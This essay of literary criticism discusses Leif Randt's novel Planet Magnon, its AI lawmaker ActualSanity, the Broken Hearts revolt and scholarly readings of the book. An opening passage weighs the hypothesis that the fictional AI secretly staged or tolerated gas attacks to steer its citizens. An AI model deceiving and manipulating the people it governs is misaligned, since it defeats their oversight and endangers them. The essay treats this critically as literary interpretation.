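The alliance benefits ActualSanity at least as much as it benefits the Dolfins, because a movement that wanted to abolish the government has given up that goal. Kleinschmidt reports a subtle suspicion, from the beginning of the novel, that ActualSanity not only tolerates the attacks but launches them itself. He does not cite a particular passage for this, but several fit.

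If ActualSanity observes everyone, as Marten believes, it should have noticed a movement active on several planets. It also chooses the workers on Toadstool, so the planet is a strange place to hide from it. The letters circulate widely even though the internet is gone. In a scene Baudisch cites, Emma says the letters are too similar and somebody must have made them up. Baudisch suspects Marten, but a reader could just as well suspect the computer, or a member of the Broken Hearts who reused a template.

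The choice of targets is also suspicious, because the Broken Hearts want to abolish ActualSanity, but the gas rises from a market, a thermal bath and summer camps. Neither Gromwell nor the blurb mentions an attack on any of the system's back-ups. According to the blurb, Marten and Emma seem to be the only people who can prevent the coup. This is advertising language, but it raises the question of what the government is doing in the meantime.

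The main objection to the idea that ActualSanity staged the revolt is that gas in public places frightens people, and ActualSanity measures fear and tries to reduce it. The thermal bath on Snoop will hold no gatherings for the foreseeable future. ActualSanity might accept a small scare to prevent a larger one, but that claim would need its own evidence. Marten says that some of its analyses fail, so it may have underestimated how unhappy some people were. The outcome also depended on Marten packing two cans and asking for a last drink, which would have been difficult to arrange even for a computer that collects data on desires.

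ActualSanity more plausibly tolerated the revolt than staged it, because tolerating it would require no plot. ActualSanity counts feelings and supports collectives, so it might treat a collective of the heartbroken as another source of information about what people want. A payment to the Broken Hearts before the first attack would make staging much more likely. An attack on one of the back-ups, or a failed attempt by ActualSanity to stop the gas, would be strong evidence against staging.

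## How German reviewers and scholars have read the novel

German critics received *Planet Magnon* warmly. In June 2015 it came second on the monthly list of best books that literary critics compile for the broadcaster Südwestrundfunk (SWR). Randt's publisher also selected praise from two reviews for its English-language page. The magazine *Kulturnews* called the book the most important German-language novel in a long time. The reviewer for *zeit.de*, the website of the weekly *Die Zeit*, praised the clever construction and the ideas, above all the question of "the value of the human flaw".

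The phrase about the human flaw suits the Broken Hearts, who defend feelings that a well-run society would prefer to smooth out. In its description on the same page, the publisher instead favors the computer, promising that it makes the fairest decisions "on the basis of perfect statistics". That is a stronger claim than even Marten would make.

In 2016 Randt won the Erich Fried Prize for his work as a whole. In her speech honouring him, the writer Eva Menasse described his language as smooth, ironic and cool, with melancholy and a gentle menace in its fine gaps, which she called "dangerous as crevasses in a glacier". One such gap in Planet Magnon is the news that Marten's parents "left our solar system".

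At a conference in Tübingen in September 2021, Stephanie Catani told Randt that the praise for all his novels was almost astonishingly uniform. Randt gave some of the credit to the Swiss writer Christian Kracht. Reviewers had harshly criticized Kracht's *Faserland* (1995), in which a rich young man drifts through Germany noticing brands, but readers and academics then restored its reputation. Randt said that by 2011 critics had learned that books like it could be literature.

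### A visitor to science fiction

The literary magazine *Metamorphosen* devoted an issue to science fiction in 2016. It announced that Randt's own stage version of *Planet Magnon* would be staged in Düsseldorf that autumn. It also printed a conversation between Randt and Kai Hirdt, who writes for *Perry Rhodan*, a German space series that had by then reached more than 2,850 instalments and sold over a billion copies.

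Hirdt was pleased that the novel had found readers outside the small niche German science fiction usually occupies, but he couldn't say what *Perry Rhodan* fans thought of it. He explained that fan magazines used to cover the whole field, so someone who bought one for *Perry Rhodan* would also have seen an article on *Planet Magnon*. Now the *Perry Rhodan* fans have their own forum, and people discuss Randt in a separate Facebook group. This separation resembles Blossom after ActualSanity switched off the internet and left each collective with its own network, though Hirdt didn't make that comparison.

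Randt admitted that he had treated science fiction with complete disrespect, because he hadn't read up on it beforehand. He had tried a few pages of one of Larry Niven's *Ringworld* novels because he liked the cover, then remembered that he didn't want to refer to other books at all. Still, he was glad to find an ambitious and fair review on a science-fiction forum.

Hirdt pointed out that the book draws on well-known science fiction, including the drug soma in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* and the social order in Neal Stephenson's *The Diamond Age*, a mid-1990s novel in which people belong to tribes scattered across the world instead of to territorial nations. Randt replied that people know many such motifs without having read the books. He had come across the work of Huxley and George Orwell at school, where he relied on summaries from a study website. He remembered *1984* by a picture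 from the film.

Hirdt compares magnon to Huxley's soma and the collectives to Stephenson's tribes. The soma comparison is weaker, because Huxley's government hands out soma to keep people content, while magnon comes from a single collective rather than from ActualSanity. The tribes are a much closer match, though Randt puts a single lawmaker above all the collectives.

Hirdt also said that a writer who invents a world must think through every part that matters to the plot, because readers notice when the writer has taken the easy way out. He didn't apply this rule to *Planet Magnon*. By this standard, Randt does very well with the collectives, which he works out in detail, including their haircuts and fish. He does less well with the computer, because he leaves out its formula. Marten, the narrator, wouldn't know the formula, but that explains its absence from his narration better than its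 absence from the glossary.

### A utopia with no way out

Metamorphosen opened the issue with a quiz asking readers which of nine kinds of fictional world best matched the Germany of 2016. One option was the "allotopia", which has its own laws and makes no reference to the known world, though the editors warned that it might be more real than one thinks. They didn't have Randt in mind, but the word fits his solar system better than "utopia" or "dystopia".

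In his chapter on the novel, Marvin Baudisch makes a similar observation about the planet Sega. Readers recognise the name of a video-game company, but Marten would not, because nothing in the story establishes that our solar system exists, let alone our companies. This makes it hard to treat the book as a simple caricature of the present. Baudisch quotes the critic Moritz Baßler, who wrote that Randt's CobyCounty novel simulates a different condition instead of parodying our society. Baudisch qualifies the claim that it isn't parody by adding "or not only".

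The case for calling the book a dystopia rests mostly on the lack of anything outside its system, which Immanuel Nover considers the mark of its post-political order. Baudisch aptly names this view "feel-good totalitarianism", though he doesn't settle on it himself. No secret police appear in the opening chapters, and most people seem well. A reader who finds the place sinister has to object to the contentment itself, or to how little anyone could do about the government if that contentment ended.

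Kleinschmidt's reading of love in the novel partly supports the view that it depicts a utopia. He contrasts the novel with the work of the sociologist Eva Illouz, who argues that free choice under capitalism has made relationships noncommittal and that women in particular are worse off for it. The Dolfins' affairs are also short, but Marten insists that the support continues after they end. Because nobody gains status from a short affair, Kleinschmidt thinks the charge of selfish self-improvement doesn't apply to the Dolfins. He also notes that the Shifts offer another arrangement, and he reads the novel as a whole as a reply to contemporary pessimism about love.

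This relies heavily on Marten's description of his own collective. Dolfins promise lasting support only to other Dolfins, and Kristen isn't one. She gets the time limit without the community that is supposed to make up for it, which makes her much like the people Illouz describes.

There is disagreement even about whether the word "democracy" applies. The interviewer for *Metamorphosen* calls ActualSanity a "democracy intelligence", while the publisher and Baudisch call the society post-democratic. The interviewer's term makes some sense if the majority's fears influence the system, as Marten believes. But a majority that has lost confidence in ActualSanity can only hope that the system will detect this and act accordingly.

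Randt said in Tübingen that the artificial intelligence in the novel refers, in a way, to the debate about Google and the question of whether such a system could replace the state. He didn't answer the question. He said more about the internet, which he had kept at a distance for years. Around the time of *Planet Magnon* he began to feel that staying away was "pretentious old man behavior", and by 2017 he was running an online publishing label, Tegel Media, with the writer Jakob Nolte. The liberation that the glossary reports after the shutdown may be less of a joke than it looks, given that Randt had long limited his own involvement with the internet.

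### Popcorn, a taxi and a dinosaur

Baudisch gives the most elaborate answer to whether the book is a utopia or a dystopia. He thinks Randt wants readers to feel drawn to both readings and then stop worrying about which is right. His argument starts from postirony, a way of writing in which a sentence can be ironic and sincere at once.

Baudisch's first example comes from one of Randt's 2014 essays on PostPragmaticJoy. At a cinema counter, the narrator orders a small salted popcorn and a Jever Fun, an alcohol-free beer. The narrator calls this a good, post-pragmatic sentence because it feels foreign to him and he means it completely. Baudisch explains that it feels foreign because it quotes *Faserland*, which opens with its narrator drinking a Jever at a fish stall on the island of Sylt. The woman behind the counter could have smirked at the allusion, but she stays serious and opens the beer,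 which makes the order sincere. For Baudisch, the reader of a postironic text is in her position. Nobody can prove that a sentence is meant honestly, but a reader can decide to take it that way, even after spotting the joke.

Baudisch thinks newer pop literature can be calmer than the older kind, now that anyone can look up a reference on a phone and knowing the right brands no longer sets people apart. In *Tristesse Royale* (1999), Kracht and four other writers talked in a Berlin hotel about an "Ironic Hell" in which every attempt to be authentic was another quotation. In Kracht's *Faserland*, the narrator tips a taxi driver lavishly so that the man will know "who the enemy is". Baudisch sees Marten's taxi ride as a reply to this scene. Marten is disgusted with himself for wanting to tip in the same spirit, but the fare display reads "ENJOY" and he has nothing to pay.

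In Baudisch's reading, Marten is at one with his collective in the prologue and first episode, then wavers between the Dolfins and the Broken Hearts in the second, before the two groups join forces in the third. The reader wavers with him. Readers who side with the Broken Hearts will see the book as a dystopia, because the group already makes the criticisms they would make, while those who prefer the Dolfins' muted happiness may take it for a utopia. Baudisch argues that the Broken Hearts' criticism remains after they give up their revolution, but that the reader can no longer treat it as the book's hidden message.

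But the contest is uneven, because the reader hears almost everything from one Dolfin. Baudisch calls this a narrative filter bubble. He connects it with the networks that serve single collectives and with the tinted windows of the bus in the prologue. He also finds it striking that a novel about communities has only one narrator. The letters and the interview by the Broken Hearts seem to offer a view from outside the bubble.

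Baudisch resolves this problem with the ingenious suggestion that the printed novel is an article Marten owes his collective. Every Dolfin has to write a theoretical article for the collective's Almanac during training, and print carries more prestige than a digital version. Marten never wrote his. "The collective is still waiting for my article," he remarks early on, and he returns to the subject several times. If the novel is that article, Marten may have made up the Broken Hearts, which would explain why Emma finds their letters so alike.

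Baudisch goes further and treats the drug as the real narrator. After taking magnon, Marten says it was as if the liquid had taken over the talking for him. Readers who enjoy Marten's style would then be getting a dose of the drug. Baudisch finds support in chapter 17, where Marten calms himself with a Celius exercise, the new name for Duncan's trick with the goose bumps. He closes his eyes and pictures the ocean on Cromit, the smoking terrace of his building and a slope of flowers on Snoop, until he tingles down to the soles of his feet. The reader knows all these places from the book, so on Baudisch's account, reading it amounts to doing the exercise.

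The best evidence for the reading is a scene in chapter 8, where Marten looks at the Dolfins' new advertising pictures of him and Emma sitting on dinosaurs. He thinks people will at first take the picture for a joke and want to laugh. After looking a little longer, they will begin to consider how attractive fairly young people and fairly dangerous predators are under a blue sky. Then comes something "almost humourless", a kind of deep emotion that he hadn't expected. Baudisch takes this as an instruction to read the novel the same way, looking first at what is there and deciding later whether it is serious.

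The photograph explains much of what it is like to read Randt, whose sentences often start out silly and end up rather touching. The Almanac theory is harder to accept. Kleinschmidt finds it appealing and thinks it would be stronger if the Dolfins do win in the end. The story also contains a precedent, since Duncan made his name with an article about his father. But if Marten invented the Broken Hearts, he presumably also invented the gas, Gromwell's alarm and half of the tour, which would leave little for the article to be about. The similar letters are weak evidence that so much of the plot is invented.

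Randt has also undermined the theory a little, perhaps unintentionally. He said in Tübingen that the first-person narrator was probably a mistake. He had wanted to write about competition between many ways of life, and he thought he should have dared to use the third person, which would have let him show more from outside. Instead the book became a very close look at a conformist Dolfin, "a harder CobyCounty" full of rules and codes. Randt considers it and his first novel among his more ambitious books, though in a way that doesn't always work, and says both were hard going. He recommends the two he wrote in a relaxed state. Baudisch admires the filter bubble as a device, but Randt sees it as a limitation. Readers are still confined to the bubble, but his remarks weaken the case that he planned it.

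Baudisch has his own reservation, and asks why Marten calls the picture only "almost" humourless. He answers that some irony remains because the book soothes its readers without saying so. He relates this to a culture of mindfulness and self-therapy, from which Randt also keeps his distance. Baudisch does not discuss the political side of this. If Marten is right about the screens over Blossom, ActualSanity calms people too. A reader who has learned not to decide between utopia and dystopia is comfortable, but has also stopped asking whether the government is good.

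### Vagueness or balance

Unlike Baudisch, who suggests a way to resolve the uncertainty, Kleinschmidt wants to preserve it. He calls Randt's method a poetics of vagueness, meaning that readers cannot be sure how to rank a text's possible meanings. Randt usually creates this uncertainty by putting opposites side by side, such as crisis and harmony, or suspense and a lack of events, rather than by leaving things out. It stays unclear whether the opposites balance.

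In the CobyCounty novel, much of the vagueness comes from small qualifying words. After Carla leaves him, Wim sits in front of the television with a pizza and tries to pretend that the dough is soggy, but has to admit that the pizza is phenomenally good. He reflects that this is "perhaps" one of his finest states in weeks. Kleinschmidt compares such qualifiers to Franz Kafka's, but notes that Kafka's characters are unsure of the powers above them, while Wim is unsure of himself. In *Planet Magnon* the vagueness is in the plot rather than the words, and the ending allows several incompatible interpretations.

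When Kleinschmidt suggested the term "vagueness" to Randt in Tübingen, Randt rejected it. He preferred "balance", saying that his statements are usually quite exact despite all the qualifiers. Kleinschmidt still used "vagueness" in his article three years later, and the two men may be describing different things in this novel. The glossary's percentages are comically exact, but a reader can know them all and still be unable to say whether the people of Blossom are free. Randt did agree that his stories hover between joking and seriousness. He said he likes jokes that are ambiguous or could pass for true statements in another mood, which he attributed to a certain sense of humour or else to an inability to make up his mind.

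Kleinschmidt's term describes the ending well, but it doesn't distinguish between kinds of open question. It harms no one if we never learn whether Marten loves the girl with the tiger mask. Uncertainty about whether people can still switch off their government, however, is part of how the inhabitants live, and it would give them reason to worry even if the reader finds it pleasant.

Hanna Schumacher reads the novel through the work of posthuman theorists, who doubt that people are sovereign, self-contained beings with clear borders between themselves and their technology. Her 2018 study, published at Warwick, examines how recent German-language books picture society, the self and art under such conditions. *Planet Magnon* is an obvious candidate, because a machine makes the laws and a drug seems to determine what its users say. Her view, as Kleinschmidt cites it, is that criticism of ActualSanity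 can hardly arise beyond its reach. This makes sense in posthuman terms, because people whom a system has shaped have no untouched self from which to oppose it. It is less obvious how this fits with the "romantic-emotional" bond she finds between Marten and the rebel leader, since such an old-fashioned attachment is hard to explain if the system shapes its people so thoroughly.

### The charge of being apolitical

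Randt's fifth novel, *Let's Talk About Feelings*, appeared in 2025. The International Literature Festival Berlin calls it a "coming-of-middle-age" story, in which subdued sadness slowly gives way to quiet euphoria. Reviewers praised it again, but according to the Goethe-Institut's *New Novel by Leif Randt Playful Seriousness*, some were tiring of beautiful surfaces and calculated restraint, and some objected that the book was apolitical. Randt had anticipated the charge of being apolitical, and in the novel a character named Marian gives a comparatively passionate defence of it.

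Marian's speech isn't necessarily Randt's opinion, and as usual in his fiction, it could be a joke that is true in another mood. Randt told the broadcaster Saarländischer Rundfunk that the novel was his "most cheerful and world-embracing book", but that doesn't answer the objection. He came closer in 2011, when *Die Zeit* headlined an interview with him with the statement that his book was political by accident.

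In *Planet Magnon*, ActualSanity has replaced all professional legislators. A novel about people who have stopped thinking about politics can still be political, and this one gives readers many reasons to consider the political questions that Marten doesn't. Randt also takes a side on happiness. In Tübingen he rejected as too one-sided the idea that people are happy only when something overwhelms them and they lose control, which puts him closer to the Dolfins than to D. and the love letters.

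The objection is stronger when applied to what Randt leaves out. He described the basic question of all his books as how to get along as well as possible under the conditions one happens to live in. A Dolfin would ask this question, which takes the conditions as given. Only the Broken Hearts want to change them, and their main grievance is about love. The novel presents a long and interesting quarrel about feelings but leaves the reader to work out the quarrel about government almost alone.
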